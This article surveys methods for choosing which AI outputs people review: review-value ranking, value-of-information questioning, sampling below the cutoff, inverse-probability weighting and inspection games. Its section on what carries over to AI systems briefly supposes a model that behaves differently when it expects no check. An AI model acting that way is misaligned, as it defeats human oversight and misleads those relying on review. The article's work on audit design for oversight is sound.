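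On new questions, the chosen options were 2.94 percentage points more accurate than those chosen by how well each model answered alone. Verifying all 700 answers led to about the same accuracy, so the gain came from judging reviewers by their reviews, and ordering the checks carefully only saved money. In a separate test on numerical reports, the method did not improve accuracy.

Different kinds of evidence can be worth more together than separately, as with the two opinions on a rare disease. If the original answer to a question is A and the reviewer chose B, the disagreement alone doesn't show which did better. Once the organisation also knows that A is correct, it can put the original one point ahead of the reviewer.

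Checking only the cases where two options disagree can show which is better without showing whether either is good. Bui and Mai compared two ways of reporting a figure in 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The two methods gave different figures in five reports, and both were wrong in all five, so those five checks were enough to prove a tie. When the researchers recalculated the figures in the other 43 reports, both methods had given the same wrong figure in 35 of them, so each method was right in only eight of the 48 reports.

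## Experiments that compare selection rules

Value-based selection was bound to do best in the hospital's queue because the figures were exact. In 2026, five research groups published experiments that test the idea under less convenient conditions. Only Park and colleagues ranked finished answers for review. The other four groups studied when AI agents should ask people for information, or which parts of a decision people should judge.

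### Ranking answers by risk and by review value

Park and colleagues built 720 answers from two public datasets. TAT-QA has questions about the tables and text of financial reports, and SciFact has scientific claims with evidence for or against them. Half of the answers were correct. The researchers made the other half wrong, for example by changing a number or stretching a finding beyond its evidence. They also wrote correct answers in the same style, so a program couldn't find the errors from length or tone alone.

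They scored each answer by

review value = risk × repairability × impact ÷ cost.

Risk is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong, and repairability is how easily someone could correct the error from the available evidence. The score is therefore close to p·s·L divided by review time. The test used the same review time for every answer. The program estimated the risk and guessed the type of error by comparing the answer with its source. The researchers had set the repairability and impact of each error type by hand.

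With time to review 20% of the answers, the rankings compared as follows:

| Ranking | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Model's confidence | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Surface features of the text | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Risk only | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Best possible | 60.0% | 60.0% |

There were 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers, so at least 60% of the wrong answers would go unreviewed under any ranking. Nearly all the answers picked for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk or by review value. But ranking by review value picked about 102 errors classed as repairable in the benchmark, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk. Ranking by review value also did better when there was time to review 5%, 10% or 40% of the answers, and when as few as 5% of the answers were wrong.

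The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Ranking by risk was a weak baseline, since ranking by the model's confidence left fewer wrong answers uncorrected, even though it found hardly more of them than chance. When the researchers used a different program to estimate risk, ranking by risk alone left 76.7% of wrong answers uncorrected and ranking by review value left 66.7%, a gain of 10 percentage points instead of 16.5. Rewording the answers to remove telltale phrases cut the original 16.5-point gain to 7.7 points.

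The result also depends on the hand-set weights. Repairability is the product of two ratings, one for whether the evidence shows what to fix and one for how clear the fix is. When both were raised by 0.2, review value lost its advantage, leaving 88.8% of wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88.1% for risk alone. When the researchers changed the ratings at random by up to 0.3, review value still did better in 84% of trials.

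No human reviewers took part, and the benchmark treated each error as either certain to be fixed or impossible to fix. The researchers both decided which types of error were repairable and gave those types the highest weights. Their experiment shows that a ranking improves when it includes roughly accurate information about repairability, but not that an organisation could get such information about its own reviewers.

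Better estimates of risk can also help. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested methods that select financial answers for review by estimating how likely each answer is to be wrong. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, methods that used only the models' outputs caught between 7% and 25% of the models' confident errors, while programs that read the models' internal activity caught between 26% and 40%. Random review would catch about 20%.

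### Severe errors that are hard to fix

Park and colleagues also measured the share of wrong answers left unreviewed when each error counts in proportion to its impact. On this measure, ranking by review value did worse than ranking by risk, leaving 66.8% unreviewed instead of 54.9%. The weights explain why:

| Type of error | Repairability | Impact | Product | Share reviewed at 20% capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
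| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 93% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 22% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 38% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

An answer that is certain to overstate its scope scores 0.18. An answer that might contain a changed number ranks higher once the risk of that error exceeds 18%, even though a changed number has half the impact of an overstated scope.

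Reviewers who can't rewrite an overstated claim can often withhold it or add a warning, but the benchmark gives no credit for either. Skipping the claim would be right if they could do nothing about it, as with the hospital's forecast. Suppose reviewers recognise 60% of overstated claims, and withholding one averts 80% of the loss. The correction probability is then effectively 0.48 instead of 0.09, and the product rises from 0.18 to 0.96, almost as high as the product for a changed number. An organisation should therefore estimate the correction probability for the most useful action its reviewers can take, which may not be repair. If no action during review would help, the organisation can still stop using AI for that kind of answer or withhold such answers by default.

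Ranking by review value doesn't always leave more of the severe errors unreviewed. In a smaller test on 200 answers, a language model estimated the risk. Adding repairability and impact to that estimate lowered the impact-weighted share of errors left unreviewed from 68.8% to 64.3%, and the share of errors left uncorrected from 75% to 72%. Adding repairability alone corrected more errors, leaving 64% uncorrected, but raised the impact-weighted share left unreviewed to 77.4%. An organisation that cares mainly about severe errors should judge its ranking by the loss averted, because a count of corrected errors gives small errors the same weight as severe ones.

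### Asking a user before acting

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to AI agents that can question a user before they act. The agent lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and writes several questions. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and how well it could do after hearing that answer. It asks the question with the highest expected gain if that gain outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise it acts. The method uses the general formula for the value of information, and a language model supplies every probability.

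The agents guessed an animal from a list of 100, diagnosed one of 15 medical conditions, recommended flights and shopped online. The researchers compared the expected value of information rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several fixed numbers and thresholds and used whichever worked best. By their count, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 experimental conditions.

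One pair of games shows how the stakes affect when the agent stops asking questions under the rule. Guessing the animal correctly earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question subtracted 0.05. In the animal game, the agent stopped after eight questions, when it was 55% confident, and guessed correctly. A 90% confidence threshold would have required 17 questions to reach the same guess. In the medical game, the same threshold would have stopped the agent after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis. Under the rule, the agent asked 13 questions and changed its diagnosis.

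The rule did worst when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing games, it scored 1.38 at a penalty of 0.10 per question, compared with 2.28 for a 50% confidence threshold. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, which is worse than the 0 an agent would have scored by asking nothing. The model's estimates of what its questions were worth were probably too high.

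Some of the successes were narrow. The largest win was at a cost of 0.05, where the rule scored 5.01 and the best alternative 3.65, but another set of results in the same paper, for the same model, games and cost, shows a smaller gap, 4.05 to 3.79. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, asking a fixed 20 questions about each animal scored slightly higher than the rule, 14.40 to 14.14. This is presumably counted as a match in the total of 18. The main advantage of the rule may be that people don't have to find a new threshold for each task and cost.

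Asking for a missing fact differs from reviewing finished work. An agent that asks a question already knows what it is unsure about, and the user's answer usually settles the matter, whereas a reviewer has to find an error that nobody has pointed out. The correction probability therefore matters much more in review. The answer also arrives before the agent has done the work, when changing course takes little effort. Finally, the agent estimates the value of its own questions, so if it is confident but wrong about what the user wants, it will calculate that asking is worth little. An organisation could still select that agent's output for review on other grounds.

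The researchers also chose the cost per question themselves rather than measuring how much questions bother people. They describe research with users as the next step.

### Choosing which parts of a decision people judge

An organisation can also have people judge only part of each case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The study divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. An AI model scored every aspect of every paper. A selection rule then chose a few aspects to add human judgements for, and a statistical model used the AI scores and human judgements to predict the average score reviewers had given the paper.

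For a single aspect, their simplest rule calculates

value of a human judgement = β² · V,

where V is the variance in people's judgements of that aspect that the AI scores don't predict, and β is how much the paper's overall score changes with each point of that unpredicted part. The result is the expected reduction in squared error. Suppose V is 0.04 and β is 5 for originality, while V is 0.09 and β is 2 for clarity. The values are then 1 and 0.36, so people should judge originality, although the AI is worse at predicting their views on clarity. The formula also gives a low value to aspects on which the AI is consistently too generous, because the statistical model can correct a steady bias without human help.

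The table shows the average error, in points on a ten-point scale, for one of the statistical models:

| Human judgements used | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.711 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Three random aspects | 0.551 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
| Three aspects with the largest β | 0.564 | 0.607 | 0.682 |
| Three aspects with the most expected disagreement between AI and people | 0.545 | 0.561 | 0.555 |
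| Three aspects with the highest value | 0.475 | 0.467 | 0.510 |
| All ten aspects, without AI | 0.481 | 0.466 | 0.497 |

Three well-chosen aspects were almost as useful as all ten. Choosing by β alone, which resembles stakes-only selection, was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons.

However, the rule chose the same three aspects for every paper (the evidence for the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed checklist of those three would have done exactly as well. In this experiment, calculating the value of information was useful only for deciding what to put on the checklist. Deciding case by case did help in a simulation where the AI's weak points varied between types of case. With 4,000 training examples and two human judgements per case, the average squared error was 3.83 when the judgements were chosen case by case and 4.62 with the best fixed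 pair.

The rule never selected ethics when people judged only a few aspects. At most 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, so judgements of it hardly varied and the formula gave them almost no value. This is a serious weakness when a problem is rare but important. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such aspects, whatever value the formula gives them. Always judging ethics used up one of the available judgements but otherwise barely changed the error.

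The results probably overstate what a conference could achieve, because a language model extracted the human judgements from the same existing reviews that supplied the scores to be predicted. In a stricter test, the researchers used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores. Adding all ten judgements reduced the error by only 0.016 to 0.043 points compared with using AI alone. Three selected aspects gave about 90% of that gain.

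A reviewer who judges three aspects out of ten makes 30% of the judgements but does more than 30% of the work, because they still have to read the paper. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved. They measured how well the selected judgements predict past scores, which may differ from how well they support a good decision.

### Several agents waiting for one person

All these methods calculate the value of a question or a review separately for each case. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) proved that such a calculation can't always give the best order when several agents share one person. In their model, each agent lacks one fact. It can search for the fact in existing records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Each task adds a penalty for every period that it remains unfinished.

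Their example has three tasks:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for a total expected loss of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, for 7.36 instead of 7.65. A is the most urgent task, but it will probably be resolved without help, which leaves the person free to help with C. The same could happen in a review queue if an automated test might soon settle one output while another needs a person's judgement.

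The researchers' method adds up the cost of each task on its own and then adds a charge for each pair of tasks that compete for the person. If neither task can make progress without an answer, the charge is

min(w₁, w₂)/a,

where w₁ and w₂ are the costs of delay and a is the chance that the person is available in any period. For two tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1, and a person available half the time, the charge is 2.

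They tested this on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. On average, its cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than having each agent search once before asking. A version without the charges for competition was 1.24% above the lowest possible cost on average, but 21% above it in the worst case. Valuing each task separately is usually good enough for a short queue. The charges mattered more as queues grew, and with 48 tasks they reduced the cost by 12%.

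Wang and colleagues also showed that asking fewer questions isn't necessarily a better use of people's time. An agent with other work to do can continue while it waits for an answer, so asking sooner may be right. In one of their examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more piece of independent work.

In a further test, GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose suppliers while a script played the person. When searches were expensive and the person was available only a quarter of the time, charging for competition saved 11% on average, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across the ten sets of tasks. When searches were equally expensive but the person was always available, charging for competition saved nothing.

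The agents made no mistakes and the script always gave the right answer, so the test measured only the timing of questions. The method also requires estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. When the estimate of the person's availability was 20 percentage points too low, the version without the charges did better.

### Do models ask about the facts that matter?

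An AI agent might ask useful questions without an explicit rule. Tang, Fan and colleagues tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and assigning nurses. In each task, a person or a program simulating one knows several facts missing from the agent's records, and the agent can ask about them before it submits a plan.

An optimisation program calculates what each fact is worth. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise the loss is the share by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a limit of 1. The value of a fact is then

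min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true).

This is the most the agent could lose under the safest plan if it doesn't know the fact. Because it measures the worst case, it doesn't require probabilities, unlike the expected value of information. The value is zero if the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about the price has no value.

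Many useful facts had a worthless twin. For example, one van's early return time changes the best routes, and a similar limit on another van doesn't. An agent that asked without considering its plan would learn both kinds of fact equally often. The table shows what four models had learned before they submitted their first plan, and how often that plan was impossible to carry out:

| Model | Questions per task | Useful facts learned | Worthless twins learned | Impossible first plans |
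|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the worthless ones, so asking more questions did not make it better at choosing which to ask.

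The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task about shared rides, one van's early return time was worth 0.353 to an agent that knew only the records, but 0.007 to one that knew all the other facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride was worth nothing on its own, but 0.141 once the agent knew the other facts. An agent that valued each question separately would not ask about the ride limit at the start. Similarly, an organisation that values checks one at a time may never start checking a new tool.

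Nineteen people played the person who knew the facts the agent lacked, in 79 sessions. After the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user did this in 7% of its replies. Experiments with simulated reviewers may therefore make human feedback look more useful than it is. Tang and colleagues built a simulated user that withheld the correcting fact at about the same rate as people did, and used it to test the four models. They ran each model once per task, so small differences between models are unreliable.

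Ask2Decide shows that current models are poor at choosing questions. The researchers suggest using the optimisation program to rank possible questions, which might help, but they have not yet tested this rule.

### What nobody has measured

No published experiment appears to have given human reviewers the same queue of real AI outputs and equal time under each of the four selection rules, then compared the losses each rule prevented. Meta's 2021 test came closest because it used real reviewers, but it ranked users' posts rather than AI outputs and measured success by the company's own predictions.

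Some existing studies could supply parts of an experiment that compares selection rules. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, each participant reviewed 12 court cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers knew the right answers but assigned the cases at random. A later trial could keep this design but use a different rule to select the cases for each group of reviewers.

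Such an experiment would also have to record when people step in. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. People could make up for the AI's lack of ability when they took over a chat, although these chats took 19% longer than comparable ones that people had handled throughout. Once customers had become upset, human help was much less effective, and chats took 41% longer. The probability of correcting a problem can therefore fall while it waits in a queue, and none of the five experiments measured this for human reviewers.

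No one has shown that an organisation can estimate correction probabilities from past reviews well enough to improve the ranking of new outputs. Measuring these probabilities would also take reviewer time, which would reduce the gain from a better ranking.

Rare but very costly errors would be the hardest part to test. If one output in 10,000 contains an error that would cost $1 million, and a trial uses 10,000 outputs for each rule, there is a 37% chance that any particular rule's outputs will include no such error. Researchers could plant severe errors, but they would then be choosing the error probability and the stakes themselves, and could measure only how well reviewers correct the errors they see.

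## Random review of outputs the rule passes over

Park and colleagues knew which answers in their benchmark were wrong because they had introduced the errors themselves. An organisation knows only about the errors its reviewers find in the outputs they read.

Under a fixed ranking, an organisation that underestimates an error rate may never find out, because the rule can pass over the outputs that would reveal the mistake. If it overestimates the rate, reviewers will usually read the outputs, find few errors and lower the estimate.

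Reviewing some low-ranked outputs at random breaks this pattern. Exploration bonuses also get unfamiliar outputs reviewed, but outputs below the cutoff still have no chance of review, so reviewers can't tell how many errors remain there.

### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. A biopsy shows whether a man has cancer, but doctors usually recommend one only if his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. They therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

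According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a study that counts only the patients who had the definitive test overestimates the first test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and underestimates its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. This problem is called verification bias, and researchers often miss it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another that found researchers had failed to recognise it in 26% of 145 studies.

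*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983. For each test result, researchers use the proportion of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many unverified patients have it, so they need to verify at least some of the patients who tested negative. Doctors have to choose those patients without regard to other signs of disease, unless the correction accounts for those signs. If they verify only the patients who look ill, the estimate will be too high.

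Some studies use a weaker check for patients who test negative. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. An organisation does something similar when it counts an unreviewed output as correct because nobody has complained.

### Estimating the errors below the cutoff

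Suppose an organisation has 10,000 outputs. Reviewers check the 1,000 with the highest scores and find 120 errors. They also check a random 300 of the other 9,000 and find six.

| Group | Outputs | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by score | 1,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 |
| Passed over | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,300 | 126 | 300 |

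The random sample had six errors in 300 outputs, or 2%, which implies about 180 errors among the 9,000 outputs the rule passed over. The targeted reviews found 120 errors, about 40% of the estimated total. Without the random sample, the organisation would have known only about those 120 and might have thought the rule had missed none.

Combining the two groups of reviews without adjustment would be almost as misleading. The reviewers read every selected output but only one in 30 of the others, so each error in the random sample stands for 30. Without that weighting, the rule would appear to catch 95% of errors, because 120 of the 126 errors found were in selected outputs.

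The estimate of 180 is rough because it depends on only six errors. The exact 95% binomial interval for the error rate is 0.74% to 4.30%, or 66 to 387 errors among the 9,000 outputs, so the targeted reviews could have found from 24% to 64% of all the errors. A sample with only one error would be even harder to interpret, because the estimate would be 30 errors with an interval from about one to 166. The simulation study that uses the PSA example similarly concludes that corrections for verification bias are inadequate when a test misses few cases.

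These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only 80%, the six errors they found suggest 7.5 in the sample and 225 among the 9,000. The selected outputs would contain 150 errors, including 30 that reviewers missed. Targeted review would then have caught 120 of 375 errors in total, or 32%.

False alarms have the opposite effect. Let r be the share of outputs that reviewers flag as wrong, h the chance that they flag a wrong output, and f the chance that they flag a correct one. Then

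true error rate = (r − f)/(h − f).

If h is 80% and f is 1%, a 2% flag rate implies a true error rate of 1.3%, or about 114 errors instead of 225. About three of the six flags would be mistakes. When errors are this rare, even a low false alarm rate can badly distort the estimate. A second reviewer could identify the false alarms by checking only the six flagged outputs.

A reviewer who knows that an output has a low score may also read it less carefully. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers first judge a sample without knowing how the original process classified it. They can then look at the classification, reconsider any disagreements and log every change. Mixing the random outputs into the ordinary queue would likewise keep reviewers from knowing which ones the rule had passed over. Mixing wouldn't help with errors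 that the scoring model rates as harmless and that also look harmless to the reviewer, so even a corrected estimate may be too low.

### Weighting reviews by their probability

An organisation doesn't have to divide outputs into one group that it always reviews and another that it samples evenly. It can give each output its own chance of review, πᵢ, as long as the chance is known and above zero. Let eᵢ be 1 if output i is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Then

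estimated number of errors = Σ eᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum covers only the outputs that people reviewed. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. An output with a one-in-30 chance of review enters the sum one time in 30 on average and counts 30 times when it does, so over many samples the estimate is right on average. In the example, the selected outputs have πᵢ = 1 and the others have πᵢ = 1/30, which gives 120 × 1 + 6 × 30 = 300. Multiplying each eᵢ by the output's stakes gives an estimate of the total loss from errors instead of their number.

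Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this weighting with a model's predictions. If fᵢ is the predicted chance that output i is wrong, their estimate of the number of errors is

Σ fᵢ + Σ (eᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ,

where the first sum covers all the outputs and the second covers the reviewed ones. Suppose a model predicts 135 errors among the 9,000 outputs passed over. It predicts five in the random sample, but reviewers find six. The extra error counts 30 times, so the estimate is 135 + 30, or 165. This is lower than 180 because the sample happened to contain outputs that looked riskier than average. If the predictions are poor, the estimate is less precise but still right on average.

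The estimate is most precise when each output's chance of review is proportional to the typical size of the model's error. For outputs that are either right or wrong, with a calibrated error probability p and stakes L, this means that the chance of review should be proportional to

L · √(p(1 − p)).

Value-based selection favours probable errors much more strongly than sampling to estimate the total loss does. If two outputs have the same stakes and error probabilities of 10% and 0.01%, and reviewers are equally effective on both, reviewing the first is worth 1,000 times as much as reviewing the second. A sample for estimating the total loss should be only 30 times as likely to include the first.

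In some of Zrnic and Candès's experiments, their method needed over 80% fewer human labels than a simple random sample used without predictions. But a model that is confident and wrong can ruin the estimate. If it gives an output a 0.1% chance of review and the output turns out to be wrong, that one error counts as about 1,000. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the targeted probabilities with uniform ones:

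π = (1 − τ) · π(targeted) + τ · π(uniform).

They choose τ using past data where they can, and set it to 0.5 by default when they collect labels one at a time. With 300 reviews for 9,000 outputs, τ = 0.5 gives every output at least a one-in-60 chance of review, so no single error can count as more than 60 errors.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a model they had deliberately trained on very little data. Surveying the people about whom the model was least certain gave a less precise estimate than surveying the same number chosen uniformly at random. Their method mixes the two approaches and was more precise than either. It estimates how large the model's errors are and, because those estimates may also be wrong, picks the mixture that would give the most precise result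 under the worst of a range of possible mistakes. With enough data and good estimates of the model's errors, the best mixture is never less precise than uniform sampling.

The weights work only if the organisation follows the probabilities it has set. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, use similar weights to test whether people and AI working together do better than either alone. After the joint work, a person or an AI agent sometimes redoes the task alone. Every task has some minimum chance of being redone, and the researchers record each probability before drawing tasks at random. They prove that bad initial estimates make the comparison less precise but don't raise the chance of a false conclusion in large samples. This result would no longer hold if staff swapped a difficult output in the sample for an easier one, because nobody would then know the true probabilities.

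### Discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers routinely do this kind of sampling. In American lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Software or search terms select documents for review. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the remaining documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed.

The tests address a long-standing problem. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work at the document-review company Relativity, describe a 1985 study of lawyers who believed their keyword searches were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents when they were finding about 20%.

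A search can miss a large share of the relevant documents even when few of the documents it discards are relevant. In one of Ahmadia and colleagues' examples, 5% of 900,000 discarded documents are relevant. That is 45,000 documents, and the search found 55,000, so it missed 45% of the relevant documents. In another, lawyers find ten relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 and estimate that the search found 67% of the relevant documents, with an interval from 41% to 83%. That interval is too narrow because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in the total number of relevant documents, which was estimated from an earlier sample.

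A dispute in the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023) shows how hard it can be to interpret such a test. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of about 590,000 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. The other side then proposed a new search term, which found 28 more. Philip Favro, the court-appointed special master, later used the sample to estimate that about 530 relevant documents remained in the pile, which had by then grown to 662,502. The exact 95% interval for that estimate is about 70 to 2,000. Favro doubted the test partly because the sample had included none of the 28 documents. But a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time, so missing them is weak evidence against the test.

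Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search, which included 18 new documents. This was sensible even if the sample was sound, because a random sample can show roughly how many relevant documents remain, but a targeted search finds them with much less reviewing. An organisation that finds six errors in its random sample should likewise look for what the errors have in common and search for others like them.

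ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discard pile can make a search look more successful than it was. It recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already read, including those they judged irrelevant. In the example with 10,000 outputs, a second person would check some of the 880 selected outputs that reviewers passed. If reviewers recognise 80% of errors, 30 errors remain among the 880.

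### When errors respond to the rule

The errors considered so far are honest mistakes, which occur at the same rate whatever the review policy. But people who gain from an error may adapt to the policy. If a company reviews every invoice over $1,000 and none below, a dishonest supplier has a reason to keep padded invoices under $1,000.

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to stop someone from breaking a rule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among the applications. The simplest version has two days and one inspection. The other player can break the rule once and sees whether the inspector comes on the first day. The inspector loses 1 if a violation succeeds, and the violator loses b if caught.

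If the inspector always comes on the same day, the violator chooses the other and always succeeds. If the inspector comes on the first day with probability 1/(b + 2), where b is the penalty, and otherwise on the second, the average loss falls to 1/(b + 2). With a penalty of 1, both the probability and the average loss are one third. The inspector should favour the second day because an early visit leaves the rest of the period unguarded. A review team with a daily quota should likewise avoid using it all in the morning.

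The inspector wants to inspect exactly when the other player breaks the rule, and the other player wants to break it exactly when there is no inspection, so neither gains by being predictable. The inspector's best policy is therefore mixed, which means choosing at random whether to inspect, with carefully set probabilities.

The inspector can announce these probabilities without weakening the policy, provided that the draw stays secret. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this inspector leadership. Von Stengel shows that the announcement can also help. If the penalty for a caught violation is severe enough, announcing the probabilities makes obeying the rule the best choice for the person being inspected, as long as any inspections remain. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies the same principle to a hospital that audits how employees use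 patient records. It argues that an audit policy, like a good encryption method, should still work when everyone knows it.

Audits also have to cover the less tempting targets. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who can make false claims for money. If a false claim pays g and a person who is caught loses P, then auditing with probability

(g − u)/P

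leaves the person an average gain of u. Setting the same u for every tempting claim ensures that no single one stands out as the best choice.

Suppose a supplier can pad a large invoice by $800 or a small one by $200. If caught, the supplier has to return the money and pay a further $1,000. The company can afford one audit for every two pairs of invoices, where each pair has one large invoice and one small one:

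| Policy | Large invoices audited | Small invoices audited | Supplier's best average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only large invoices | 50% | 0% | $200 |
| Equalise the gains | 40% | 10% | $80 |

Moving a fifth of the audits to small invoices cuts the supplier's maximum gain by 60%. To remove the gain entirely, the company would have to audit 44% of large invoices and 17% of small ones.

Das and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, the auditor gains nothing by waiting to see the mix of claims before setting the audit rates. A higher penalty never hurts the auditor in their model, but Blocki and colleagues point out that heavy punishment has its own harms in practice, such as a fearful workplace. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) adds that some auditors can check only some targets. If a hospital has one pharmacist, everyone may be able to guess that few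 medication summaries will be randomly checked.

### What carries over to AI systems

The games apply directly to people who use an AI system dishonestly, such as a supplier who submits a padded invoice to an AI agent. The supplier knows what they could gain from a false invoice and fears the penalty.

An AI system's errors may not depend on the review rule at all. A model that misreads a date does so whether or not anyone will check. Training could still concentrate errors in unreviewed outputs without any intention on the model's part. If a company retrains a model on reviewers' corrections, the errors that reviewers never see may survive while others disappear. A system that could predict which outputs people would check, and that behaved differently when it expected no check, would be much closer to the violator in the games.

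Penalties may not deter AI models. Das and colleagues assume that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so anyone who knew an audit was coming would gain nothing from a false claim. A fine would have no effect on an AI model. A company can retrain the model or stop using it, but whether that prospect changes the model's behaviour depends on what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve. The exact audit rates also depend on what the violator gains from each kind of error, which people can read from an invoice but not from an AI system.

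Random inspection is useful even without a penalty. If the penalty in the two-day game is zero, an inspector who catches a violation only prevents the loss, but inspecting at random still halves the average loss compared with a predictable inspection. The violator has no reason not to try, so the protection comes only from the violations that inspectors stop. For AI outputs, this protection requires review before release. The lack of a penalty also shifts review further towards high-stakes outputs. If the supplier only had to return the money, the company's best policy would be to audit half the large invoices at random and none of the small ones.

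Von Stengel's game also assumes that an inspection always reveals a violation. If reviewers recognise only 60% of errors, reviewing 40% of outputs provides no more protection than reviewing 24% and catching every error in them.

The assumption that a discovered violation ends the game may suit AI better than it suits people, because one model can produce thousands of outputs. Suppose reviewers check a random 2% of outputs and recognise 60% of the errors in them. They would probably miss a single error, but if the same model made 100 similar errors, they would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one. The company could then stop using the model for that task.

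### How large should the random share be?

Random reviews take time from targeted ones. Suppose the organisation with 10,000 outputs had spent its 300 random reviews on the next 300 outputs in the ranking instead, and that 4% of those were wrong. Reviewers would have found 12 errors instead of six. If an average error costs $500, targeted review would have prevented another $3,000 in losses. But the organisation learned from the random sample that it could expect about $90,000 in losses from outputs below the cutoff. That knowledge is worth the $3,000 only if the organisation might act on it, for example by hiring reviewers or correcting its scores.

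The first random reviews are the cheapest, since they replace the targeted reviews at the bottom of the list. They also add the most precision. The table shows what the organisation would know about the 9,000 outputs if 2% of the sample were wrong:

| Random reviews | Errors found | 95% interval for errors among the 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 22 to 633 |
| 300 | 6 | 66 to 387 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 110 to 276 |

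The number of random reviews needed depends on how far the true error rate is from the threshold at which the organisation would change its policy. In Khosravi and Huo's analysis, the evidence needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of that distance. If the true error rate is 2% and the threshold is 4%, about 300 random reviews would give the organisation roughly an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below the threshold. With a 3% threshold, it would need about 1,200 for the same chance.

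This also suggests where to concentrate checks when several comparisons matter. In simulations with one comparison much harder than the other, Khosravi and Huo's method reached the right conclusion 77% of the time, compared with 65% for a standard method based only on variance and cost. When the two comparisons were equally hard, their method was right less often than the standard one (39% compared with 44%).

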